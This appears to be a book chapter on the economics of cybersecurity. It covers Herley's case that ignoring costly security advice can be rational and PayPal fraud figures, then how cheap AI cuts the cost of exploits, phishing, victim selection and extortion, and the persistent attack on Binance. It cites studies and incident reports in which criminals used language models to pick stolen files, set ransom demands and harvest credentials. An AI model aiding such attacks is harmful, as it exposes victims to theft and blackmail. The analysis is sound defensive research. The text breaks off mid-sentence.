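Murphy and Stone attribute the breach to Chinese state actors, so Equifax could not have relied on being an unprofitable target.

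## When ignoring security advice is rational

Equifax employed people to patch its servers, but most computer users have to look after their own security in their own time, and they ignore much of the expert advice they get. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that they are right to reject it, because following it costs them more than it saves. Other security researchers have usually blamed users' laziness, or software that makes safe behaviour too difficult.

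### One second a day

Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends effort on it, often every day. The attack it guards against harms only a small share of people in a given year. Banks also refund most stolen money, so victims mainly lose the time it takes to sort out the mess. On Herley's account, advice does more good than harm only if

ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the effort the advice takes, Δp is the amount by which it lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers. Advice can't lower the chance by more than the chance itself, p, so it can never save more than p × H.

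Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Following advice that takes longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly. If it prevents only half the attacks, the limit is half a second. Herley omits this halving in one of his examples. He estimates that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and allows 0.36 seconds a day for advice that halves the risk, but his formula gives 0.18.

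He also estimated the cost in dollars, valuing the time of the roughly 180 million American adults who were online at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, an hour of everyone's time was worth $2.6 billion, so advice that takes each user an hour a year has to prevent at least that much harm a year to be worth following. Advice that takes a minute a day costs $15.9 billion a year. At the time, the US government's computer emergency team offered users 51 security tips, each at least a page long.

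This limit works better for new advice than for advice people already follow. If half of all users avoid an attack by following the advice, the number of victims doesn't include the harm they escaped. Similarly, a low number of measles cases where most people are vaccinated doesn't mean vaccination achieves little. Herley could reply that most users were ignoring the advice anyway, with no obvious ill effects.

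### Passwords, web addresses and warnings

Websites told users to choose long passwords with a mixture of characters, avoid dictionary words, never write a password down or share it, change it often, and use a different one for every account. The average user had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, so following the last rule alone would have meant remembering almost four times as many.

A strong password does not protect against phishing or keylogging, which capture strong and weak passwords alike. If a site locks an account after a few wrong guesses, a six-digit PIN is enough to stop someone guessing at the login page. Strength matters when a thief can test guesses on his own machines, for example after stealing a site's password file. Frequent password changes help only if the thief waits weeks before using a stolen password.

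Herley admits that nobody knew how many people lost accounts through weak or reused passwords. He counts this against the people giving the advice, who can't show that it is worth the effort, but he can't show the opposite either. In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), he was more cautious, saying it was unclear whether the benefits of stronger passwords outweighed the drawbacks. That is easier to defend than the 2009 paper's claim that users' rejection of advice is "entirely rational".

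Herley's case against reading web addresses is stronger, because he had an estimate of the harm. To recognise a phishing site, users had to notice that "PayPa1" ends in the digit 1, and to know that an address beginning with PayPal's real one can still belong to somebody else. Some genuine banks used addresses that didn't contain the bank's name. Herley and Florêncio put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Victims' clean-up time added an average of 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, far more than the harm would justify even if it were ten times his estimate.

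Browsers also warn users when they can't verify a site's certificate, which is meant to prove that the site is genuine. Herley found that phishing sites almost never set off these warnings, because nearly all of them had no certificates. The warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or contained mistakes, so as far as he could tell, every warning was a false alarm.

But Herley also explains that attackers avoided certificates because they didn't want to trigger a warning, so the warnings may have prevented some attacks without ever appearing on a victim's screen. He accepts that browsers still need certificates. His evidence shows only that a user who clicked past a warning was very unlikely to suffer for it.

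### The PayPal figure

Herley uses PayPal to estimate how much password advice could save. PayPal's head of security, Michael Barrett, had put the company's total fraud at "forty-one basis points", or 0.41%. Herley converts this to 0.49% of PayPal's revenue, or $8.8 million, and divides it by 70 million active users. He concludes that security advice should take each user no more than about a minute a year.

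Applying the rate to revenue is a much bigger mistake than the 0.49% slip. The 2008 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of eBay, which then owned PayPal, defines PayPal's loss rate as a share of the money that passed through its system. Barrett's comparison of his figure with those of credit card companies, in the original Computer Weekly interview, *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*, also suggests a share of payments. PayPal handled $60.1 billion of payments in 2008.

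| | Herley's calculation | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 0.49% | 0.41% |
| Applied to | Revenue of about $1.8 billion | Payments of $60.1 billion |
| Yearly loss | $8.8 million | $247 million |
| Loss per active user | 12.6 cents | $3.52 |
| Equivalent time at the minimum wage | 1 minute | 29 minutes |

The corrected loss per user is 28 times Herley's. It may be somewhat too high, because eBay gives a loss rate of only 0.29% for 2007. Jones (2008), in *A Look at PayPal's Q3 2008 Financial Results*, gives the same rate for the third quarter of 2008, on payments of $14.8 billion. That is a loss of about $43 million in three months, almost five times Herley's annual figure.

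Better passwords could have prevented only part of this loss. Barrett said that phishing wasn't high on the list of causes, and the loss rate, as defined in PayPal's *2022 Global Impact Report*, also covers disputed card payments and the cost of protecting buyers and sellers. However, PayPal was only one of a typical user's 25 accounts, so Herley shouldn't have compared its losses alone with the cost of all security advice. A weaker form of his conclusion still holds. Twenty-nine minutes a year is less than five seconds a day, which is too little for daily checks but enough to set up a few good passwords.

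PayPal later reduced fraud while taking almost none of its users' time. *The Role of Data Science in Maintaining Trust and Responsible Innovation* (PayPal, 2022) reports a loss rate of 0.09% for the third quarter of 2021 and attributes it to software that runs hundreds or thousands of risk checks during a transaction.

### Does the advice work?

Herley did praise one kind of training, which shows a lesson only to people who have just fallen for a fake phishing email, so nobody else loses any time. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) evaluated this training in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, using data on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

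The organisation randomly divided its employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, which was either general or adapted to the email that had fooled them.

On average, across the study's ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, compared with 12% of the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 percentage points means training prevented roughly one click for every 60 emails. The content of the email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

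More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the static lessons did no better afterwards.

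Employees also had to take a longer security course every year, and those who had taken it recently clicked just as often as those who had taken it long before. This course is harder to justify by Herley's standard because it takes up everyone's time. The short lessons wasted little time, since most people closed them at once.

The result was worse in an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which followed about 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Among those who received voluntary training after a mistake, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 of those who received none. A later, smaller study by Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but that an email warning people about the consequences of another failure worked equally well.

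These trials support Herley's claim that much security advice achieves little, but they don't show that phishing is a minor threat. Herley wanted to target the people at risk, and at UC San Diego Health that was most of the workforce, since 56% of employees clicked a phishing link at least once in eight months. However, the study covered only one organisation and counted clicks, which are less serious than handing over a password. It also didn't test whether training makes employees report suspicious emails sooner, which could protect their colleagues.

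Official password advice has moved partly toward Herley's position. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discouraged websites from requiring a mixture of character types, and its 2025 revision forbids the requirement, according to a comparison by Rolling Thunder Security. *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, by Schneier, quotes a 2024 draft that also barred websites from requiring regular password changes. The final version keeps that ban, but websites must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

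NIST now requires at least 15 characters, up from eight, for a password that is a user's only protection, but still accepts eight alongside a second factor. Herley's six-digit PIN would fail this rule, but he was considering an attacker who guesses at the login page, and the extra length helps most against one who has stolen the password file. NIST writes its rules for the organisations that run login systems, so the rules can spare users some effort even if users never read them.

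### Rational or merely harmless

Herley thinks users understand the risks better than the people who advise them. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested how well people choose when they know the exact risks. They gave 150 American online workers simulated bank accounts that could each hold up to $5 of real money, and had them log in regularly for five days. A script occasionally "hacked" an account and emptied it.

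Each participant learned the risk of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk two-factor login would remove (50% or 90%), then decided whether to use it. With $5 in the account, two-factor login saved an average of 2.5 cents per run of the script in the safest condition and $2.25 in the most dangerous one. A person on the minimum wage earns those amounts in about 12 seconds and 19 minutes. The researchers timed the logins and estimated each person's wage to see which choice was better.

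Slightly more than half of the participants chose correctly, though tossing a coin would be right about half the time in a yes-or-no decision. In the medium-risk conditions, 58% chose correctly the first time they played and 69% the second time. People did worst when the risk was lowest, presumably because many turned on two-factor login when it wasn't worth the trouble. They used it more often when the risk was higher, so they didn't ignore the odds, but the best predictor of their choices was their own earlier behavior. Participants also knew the odds, which nobody tells users outside the experiment.

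A choice is rational if it was the better bet given what the person could reasonably have known, whether or not it led to harm. Someone who won't spend two minutes setting up a backup of her photos has made a poor choice, even if she never loses them. But it is rational for her to decline to spend six hours a year reading web addresses, even if she one day falls for a phishing site.

Herley sometimes treats a harmless habit as if it were a reasoned decision. He points out that most users ignore advice on passwords "without apparent ill effect", which shows only that the habit is usually harmless. He also argues that users have weighed the advice and decided it isn't worth the effort, but people who had never thought about it would behave in the same way. His calculations can show that users are probably better off ignoring a rule, but not that this is why they ignore it. Someone who has weighed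 the risk will take more care if attacks become more common, while someone following a habit may not notice.

### Advice that passes the test

Herley doesn't think all security advice is bad, and he notes at the end of his paper that it shouldn't encourage anyone to ignore such advice. Some advice takes little enough time to pass his test. In his example, an attack takes up six minutes of the average user's time each year. Turning on automatic updates might take two minutes once, and would then be worthwhile even if it prevented only a small part of that harm each year.

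The answer is less clear for two-factor login. If entering a code takes ten seconds, a site that asks for one twice a week takes up 17 minutes of a user's time a year, which outweighs the harm from the attack. A site that remembers the user's computer and asks once a month takes up two minutes, so the code is worth entering if it prevents more than a third of the harm. For an account with more at stake, even entering a code twice a week could be worthwhile.

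Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations would get more for their money from hardware security keys and password managers than from training. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct site checks the web address for users, a task Herley thought wasn't worth their time. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require services at the middle of three security levels to offer at least one login method that resists phishing. Such tools can be awkward to use, so they also take some effort.

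A more serious objection is that a user's carelessness can harm other people. Criminals use infected home computers to send spam. For the spam campaign of 350 million emails, Herley estimates that recipients wasted about $28,000 worth of time, ten times what the spammer earned. This is an externality, like the damage a careless firm does to others. If an infection wastes 10 hours of the owner's time and 20 hours of other people's, and 1% of computers become infected each year, prevention is worth three seconds a day to society but only one to the owner. It can then be rational for her to ignore advice even when doing so harms society overall. Making updates automatic might solve this problem, but appealing to her self-interest won't.

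Herley's argument also depends on banks covering losses. He cites Regulation E, an American rule that limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, even if she had written her PIN on her card. The rule doesn't help people whom a fraudster has persuaded to send the money themselves, as in investment fraud, and many of them presumably never get it back.

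Stronger passwords would have done little for those victims, so this objection doesn't justify the rules that Herley criticised. It does support other advice, such as phoning a known number before wiring a large sum. A five-minute call costs about $1.20 at Herley's hourly rate, so calling before every $100,000 transfer is worthwhile if it stops one fraud in every 80,000 transfers. Few people make such transfers often, so the advice places no daily burden on most people. Warnings also work better when they are rare. In PYMNTS's *Block and PayPal Say Scams Are Now an Industry*, PayPal's representatives say that too many prompts teach users to click through them without reading.

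Finally, an average loss doesn't show whether some users suffer ruinous losses. Herley's example assumes that every victim loses 10 hours, which averages six minutes per user. If one user in 10,000 also lost $200,000 each year, the average loss would rise by $20, or 83 minutes at his hourly rate. Most people would pay more than $20 to avoid that risk, just as they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Herley is right that advice-givers shouldn't treat the worst case as typical, but users who couldn't afford to lose $200,000 shouldn't base their decisions only on the average loss.

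The harm isn't always financial. OneSpan's *Phish for Thought* (2020) describes Patricia Reilly, an employee of Peebles Media Group who fell for a fraudulent email. She lost her job and ended up in court with her employer, although the judge wasn't convinced that she had breached her duty to the company.

People also differ in how much they could lose and how long a precaution takes them. Redmiles and colleagues estimated from their data that if everyone adopted two-factor login, the wasted time could outweigh the benefit. The benefit could outweigh the time if the only people who adopted it were those who face higher risks or can log in faster.

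## What cheap AI labour changes for profit-seeking attackers

Most people who escape cybercrime do so partly because human work is expensive. Klara can attack only as many people as she has time for, and a spammer earns too little per message to pay anyone to personalise it. AI systems now do some of this work for cents, so criminals may find it worth attacking people they used to leave alone.

Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues made this argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). Attackers, they wrote, could go broad or deep but almost never both. One kind put great effort into a single valuable target, such as a bank. The other kind ran the same crude attack on millions of people. An ordinary person therefore had little reason to fear an attack designed for her. Carlini and colleagues expected large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to make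 tailored attacks cheap enough to use on everyone. They give the value of an attack as

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of people affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

Suppose one program has 10 million users and another has 10,000. The second is probably easier to break into, but not a thousand times easier, so a human attacker earns more by studying the first. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to a few dollars, the second becomes worth attacking too. AI could also raise the profit per exploit by working out what each victim would pay most to protect.

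### What an attempt costs

Carlini and colleagues tested part of this by searching the Enron emails for passwords, as a thief might. The emails are half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of an American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, and the most cost-efficient models cost $60 to $100.

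The model was much better, but at least 40 times as expensive. By their calculation, using it was profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A modern mailbox would probably yield fewer passwords, because people are less likely to email them than they were in 2002.

A second test looked for flaws in 200 browser extensions (small add-on programs), each with fewer than 1,000 users. It cost $270. The model flagged 54 possible flaws, and human reviewers confirmed 19, three of them serious. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 to find and affected fewer than 1,000 users, so an attacker would have needed to make more than 9 cents per user to cover the search. Criminals once paid 10 to 18 cents for control of a whole computer, and these flaws probably gave an attacker less control than that. Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely to be profitable yet.

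In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test in which AI attacks would have made a small profit. Their project, for Anthropic's fellows programme and the research training programme MATS, used smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. An attacker who finds the right flaw can take the money at once, so researchers can price an exploit by running it on a simulated copy.

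OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts that had no known flaws and at least $1,000 that a thief could take. This cost an average of $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total. GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694 in simulated revenue, for a profit of $218. About one attempt in 1,425 succeeded, bringing in an average of $1,847. The average attempt therefore earned $1.30 and cost $1.22, which meets the profit condition.

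That is a very thin margin. If a scan of this size finds two flaws on average, about 40% of such scans will find one or none by chance, and at these values the attacker then loses money. The bill also leaves out the researchers' time. But with such a thin margin, small savings make a large difference. Xiao and colleagues found that newer Claude models used 66% or 70% less computation per successful exploit than models from six months earlier (they give both figures). If the whole bill had fallen by 70%, the profit would have been about $2,650, about twelve times as much.

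Models have also become better at this work. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 smart contract flaws. A model released in February 2026 scored 71% at exploiting them, compared with 33% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. The benchmark uses flaws that human auditors had already found, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker would spend looking for new ones.

Some criminals steal access to AI instead of paying for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took AI keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service, from the companies they broke into. One attacker used a stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks at its owner's expense. Using a stolen key still has a cost, because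 the attacker could sell it to other criminals instead.

AI saves attackers less where the work was already cheap. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found that unskilled criminals had little use for AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. AI was catching on mainly in businesses that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts, and in some romance scams.

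### Phishing and the conversation that follows

Whether personalising spam with AI pays depends on how much a victim is worth. For the pharmacy spammer, tailoring was worth only two or three thousandths of a cent per email. Having AI read an email in the Enron test cost 12 to 20 thousandths of a cent. If writing one costs at least as much, AI at those prices was several times too expensive for that spammer.

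The average loss in the phishing complaints that the FBI received was roughly $1,100. At a fiftieth of a cent per message, a fraud that takes that much from each victim covers the cost of its messages if one in five million succeeds. Carlini and colleagues cite studies suggesting that language models may already write targeted phishing emails as well as human experts do.

The larger saving comes after someone replies. In the earlier example, the Nigerian scammer lost $10,000 on a plausible email because each correspondence cost him $30 in time. If AI handles each correspondence for 30 cents, he makes $19,700 from the plausible email and only $9,970 from the absurd one. A scammer with cheap AI should therefore drop the claim to be from Nigeria, which would make his emails harder to spot for people who have learned to recognise scams by their absurdity.

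### Choosing victims

Having an AI read the Enron emails cost 40 to 67 cents per employee at early 2025 prices. People who hijacked email accounts by hand took about three minutes to assess each account, which is 36 cents of work at the US minimum wage. The AI wasn't cheaper than a quick human look, but it read every message.

AI can't make up for a shortage of things worth finding. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a million random internet pictures for sensitive financial documents. It flagged 210, of which 12 were real. At about a cent per picture, each real one cost over $800 to find.

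None of these tests measured how well AI predicts who is a viable target, but an attacker needs that skill much less when attempts are cheap. The earlier example had a million people, one viable target in a hundred, a gain of $9 per success and the 90% score. If AI cuts the cost of a failure from $1 to one cent and nothing else changes, G/C rises from 9 to 900.

| | A failure costs $1 | A failure costs 1 cent |
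|---|---|---|
| Result of attacking everyone | Loss of $900,000 | Profit of $80,100 |
| Best share of viable targets to attack | 34% | 98% |
| Best share of other people to attack | 1.3% | 62% |
| Total number attacked | About 16,000 | About 626,000 |
| Profit from the best strategy | About $18,000 | About $82,300 |

The required slope of the ROC curve falls from 11 to 0.11, so the attacker maximises profit by attacking everyone except those who are clearly not worth the cent an attack costs. Attacking everyone also becomes profitable, and an elevenfold cut in cost would have been enough to break even. Sorting targets, which used to turn a ruinous loss into a small profit, now adds only about $2,200.

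The number of successful attacks roughly triples, but the number of people attacked rises almost fortyfold. Attackers gain nothing from nearly all the extra people. Those people may still be harmed, since a firm that can't pay a ransom has lost its files anyway.

Because only the combination of cost, gain and density matters, cutting the cost a hundredfold helps the attacker about as much as making viable targets a hundred times more common. If one person in 9,000 is viable, this cut raises the share of viable targets he should attack from 0.2% to 36%, so rarity protects these people much less than it did.

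### Turning access into money

AI has a more direct effect on what a thief can get from a victim. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of everyone, although some people have backups and others have little on their computers that they would miss. Carlini and colleagues gave a model all of each Enron employee's emails, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use.

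Searching everyone's mail this way would have cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer with only that one secret would have needed to get that much from the man to break even. But the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. One small model that Carlini and colleagues used cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 did at launch, and it was better at finding passwords.

AI also lets thieves target victims whose language they can't read. When Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents, half of them containing passwords, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The language model did about equally well in every language.

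Criminals have used AI in much the way the paper imagined. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used its AI model, Claude, in almost every part of his operation. He targeted at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services, and demanded six-figure sums from some of them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. Claude chose which files to take and used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware & IA*, reported that extortionists were using AI to carry out attacks and to find value in stolen data.

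We can't tell from these cases how much more victims paid, because the figures are demands rather than payments. The smart contract study has a cleaner comparison, in which two models exploited the same flaw in simulation. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for every other place where the flaw would work.

Smart contracts are an unusually easy case, though, because the thief needs no mule and no cooperation from the victim. Bank accounts are harder to steal from. Carlini and colleagues had a model work through a bank's website and order a $500 transfer, at a cost of $3. The real bank would have asked the customer to confirm a payment to a new recipient, and even if the payment had gone through, the thief would still have needed a mule.

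### The risk of being caught

Murphy and Stone expect AI to make criminals harder to identify. Investigators look for reused code, familiar tools and patterns in working hours. An AI system can write new code for each attack and work around the clock. Using a stolen AI key also helps hide the criminal, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

A criminal who uses a commercial AI service leaves a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), and 67% of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools. Losing an account is a much smaller penalty than arrest, and nobody knows how many malicious accounts the company missed. AI also doesn't stop attackers from making careless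 mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server and several of his access credentials.

The expected penalty matters more when the other costs of an attack are low. Suppose each attempt carries a one-in-a-million chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid. That adds 10 cents to the cost of an attempt. He would barely notice the increase on a $1 attempt, but it raises the cost of a one-cent attempt to 11 cents, which makes attacking everyone in the example unprofitable again.

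This assumes that an attacker's legal risk grows with the number of attempts. It may not, since someone who already faces prison for a thousand attacks has little more to fear from the next thousand. But a large campaign gives the police more evidence and more reason to look for the attacker.

### Murphy and Stone's prediction

Murphy and Stone predict that far fewer trailing-edge organizations, their term for weakly defended firms, will escape attackers' notice. They expect that one attacker will be able to hand most of the work to AI and run many attacks at once, that people without technical training will be able to attack, and that both kinds of attacker will worry less about arrest. The prediction assumes that AI keeps improving and that criminals can get models that will help them.

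*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives estimates that support Murphy and Stone's view that a shortage of skilled attackers has kept the number of attacks down. It models a ransomware gang of ten people who attempt 200 attacks a year, succeed in 6.4% of them, and collect $165,000 from each success. The gang takes in about $2.1 million a year, or $10,600 per attempt. At $30,000 a year, the model's figure for a Russian security professional's salary, the members' time costs only about $1,500 per attempt.

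If these estimates are roughly right, such attacks already pay well, and the gang doesn't carry out more because it has only ten people. AI that made each member ten times as productive would then matter much more because it let the gang carry out more attacks than because it lowered the cost of each one.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that cheap AI could even shift the balance in their favour. Attackers could always make money directly from a rare exploit, while only well-funded companies could afford to search their own software thoroughly. AI lowers the cost of finding flaws, testing them and drafting repairs, all of which are useful to ordinary defenders.

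Murphy and Stone accept much of this for companies like Google. They cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment on both sides tends to favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. A defender who searches hard enough can find nearly every flaw, but one who searches a little will mostly find different flaws from those the attacker finds. AI may therefore help the best-defended firms while making things worse for the rest.

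Weakly defended firms are usually exposed because they don't install fixes that already exist. Google's flaw-hunting team reports that vendors fix about 97% of the new flaws it finds before its deadline for publishing them. AI could help by keeping track of a firm's computers, and it might have found the server that Equifax forgot. But somebody still has to connect the AI to the firm's network, pay for it and act on what it finds.

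Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. An attacker whose AI is wrong 10% of the time loses about 10% of his income, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A security team that trusts a wrong answer may ignore a real break-in, so its staff have to check the AI's work. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) includes this checking time in a model of teams that monitor company networks, and finds that at current prices AI would lose money in most of the set-ups it considers. The result depends mainly on how much the AI can do alone, so it could change quickly if models become reliable enough to trust.

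### Who collects the money

Another reply to Murphy and Stone is that a criminal still needs people to turn access into money. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments, up to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Generative AI was a common subject in the communities that discuss hacking tools, stolen data and fraud methods, but it rarely came up in those that deal with forged identities, attacks on banks and money laundering.

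The contrast is only suggestive, because people may use AI without discussing it and the banking and laundering communities are small. But it fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that the hard part of many criminal businesses is boring work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. They also think AI may eventually help with this work, since legitimate companies are building tools for it.

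How much protection this gives depends on when the human work comes. Suppose 10 cents of the original $1 per attempt pays for work that AI can't do, and AI makes the rest a hundred times cheaper. The cost then falls only to about 11 cents, and attacking everyone still loses money. But a profit-seeking attacker should now go after 79% of viable targets, up from 34%.

Needing to pay people protects potential victims even less if they are needed only after an attack has succeeded. An attacker who paid someone $5 to collect each $9 would still gain $4 each time, and should still attack 95% of viable targets. A fixed supply of helpers would limit him much more. For example, if a gang's mules can empty only 40 accounts, the gang gains nothing by using AI to steal a million more passwords.

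Some attackers will also arrive after someone else has taken the money. Other people soon exploited both flaws in the smart contract study. A real thief used one to take about $1,000 four days after the AI found it, and a well-meaning hacker used the other to rescue the money and return it to its owners.

Competition of this kind lowers the average gain. If ten attackers share the victims in the example equally, each can expect 90 cents per viable target instead of $9, and the share of viable targets that is most profitable for him to attack falls from 98% to 80%. The gain would have to fall a hundredfold to bring that share back to 34%. Competition can therefore take away most of the attackers' profit and still leave their victims at risk.

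### Attacks and payments since 2025

Murphy and Stone presented their argument in August 2025, and the number of attacks has risen, as they predicted. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts the increase at 45% and Chainalysis puts it at 50%, while total payments stayed roughly flat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis describing this as "more work for less for attackers".

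The reworked example partly fits this pattern. As attempts become cheap, the average gain per person attacked falls from about $1.90 to 14 cents. But the attacker's total profit rises more than fourfold, and there is no sign that ransomware gangs' combined profits rose by anything like that much. More victims refused to pay, and more gangs may have been competing for those who would.

The falling price of access to victims' networks also suggests that gangs are short of victims who pay, not of ways to get in. If getting in were still the hardest part of the business, gangs would presumably have bid the price up. TodayOnChain attributes the fall partly to AI tools, although it began in 2023, before AI could do much of an attack on its own.

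Small organisations stop a smaller share of attacks. In Sophos's 2026 survey, those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before the criminals could lock files or demand money, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. This supports Murphy and Stone's view of who is most exposed, but it doesn't show that AI has caused more attacks on small firms.

It is hard to say how many attacks involve AI. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) describes a survey in which 84% of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI. Victims can seldom know this, and many would suspect it from a well-written email alone. The FBI logged about 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. Those losses were only about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, but many victims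 won't have realised that AI was involved. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,600, twice the overall average.

AI does most of the work in some attacks. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one 34-hour stretch, he collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Hughes and colleagues, who studied ordinary forum users some months earlier, found little disruption. Both accounts could be right if a few capable groups are well ahead of everyone else in using AI.

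Security companies were still treating such attacks as new in November 2026. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026), Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI forecasts that AI will make ransomware more dangerous and more profitable within a year. That month Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, described a ransomware operation run partly by a person and partly by an AI agent, the first of its kind that his team at the security company Bitdefender had investigated. The victims were schools, which rarely have much money for security or ransoms.

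## What persistence does to the odds

When attempts are cheap, more people are worth attacking, but a profit-seeking attacker still leaves a target alone when another is more profitable. A persistent attacker such as Paddy, who wanted one list from one computer, won't switch to easier victims, so their availability doesn't protect his target.

Security companies call attackers of this kind "advanced persistent threats". Schneier (2011), in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)*, came to accept the term because such attackers change what a defender has to achieve. Being more secure than almost everyone else is enough against an ordinary criminal, but other people's security is irrelevant when an attacker wants you in particular.

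Suppose a firm and all its neighbours each let in one attempt in 100, and the firm then improves its defences so that only one in 200 gets through. An opportunistic attacker will now target a neighbour instead, so the firm's risk from that attacker falls to almost nothing. A persistent attacker who makes 500 independent attempts still has a 92% chance of getting in, down from 99%.

Herley's count of attackers implies that any given user is unlikely to face a persistent one. But if a user does face one, neither the small number of attackers nor the rarity of viable targets protects them.

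Persistence doesn't require skill. *Types of Attack* (2012) rates an attacker's skill separately from his focus on one victim. Schneier expected persistent attackers to be more skilled, better funded and more patient than others, which made sense when every attempt took human work. If attempts take little enough work, a mediocre attacker can be persistent too.

### Five months at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after spending five months getting into its employees' computers, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor, but North Korea denied it.

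In June, an engineer on the team that looked after Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool through a malicious search ad. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. Many thieves would have moved on to another target, but these attackers had already learned what the engineer did and whom he worked with.

In September the attackers approached another Binance engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how a fake recruiter shared a social media account full of personal photos to win his trust. Near the end of a second interview, the engineer downloaded a coding "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one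 they had first hacked in June. Nine days later, they used that engineer's credentials to run a script that emptied the wallets, moving the first 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that cryptocurrency platforms froze about $2.7 billion of the money, which left the thieves with about $3.6 billion to launder. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds straight to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers paid only a tenth of the remaining value, the group received $360 million, enough to pay 7,200 people $10,000 a month for five months.

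Binance had also stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year. Even if the same group was behind all of them, $360 million would still average about $6 million per attempt, including the failures.

TraderTraitor is an imperfect example of a persistent attacker, because it wants money and would presumably have moved on if another exchange had offered more for the effort. But few other places hold billions of dollars that a thief can move in minutes, so a profit-seeker had good reason to persist. We also can't tell from one success how often persistence works, since failed five-month campaigns seldom make the news.

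### When to stop trying

An attacker who has failed should try again as long as

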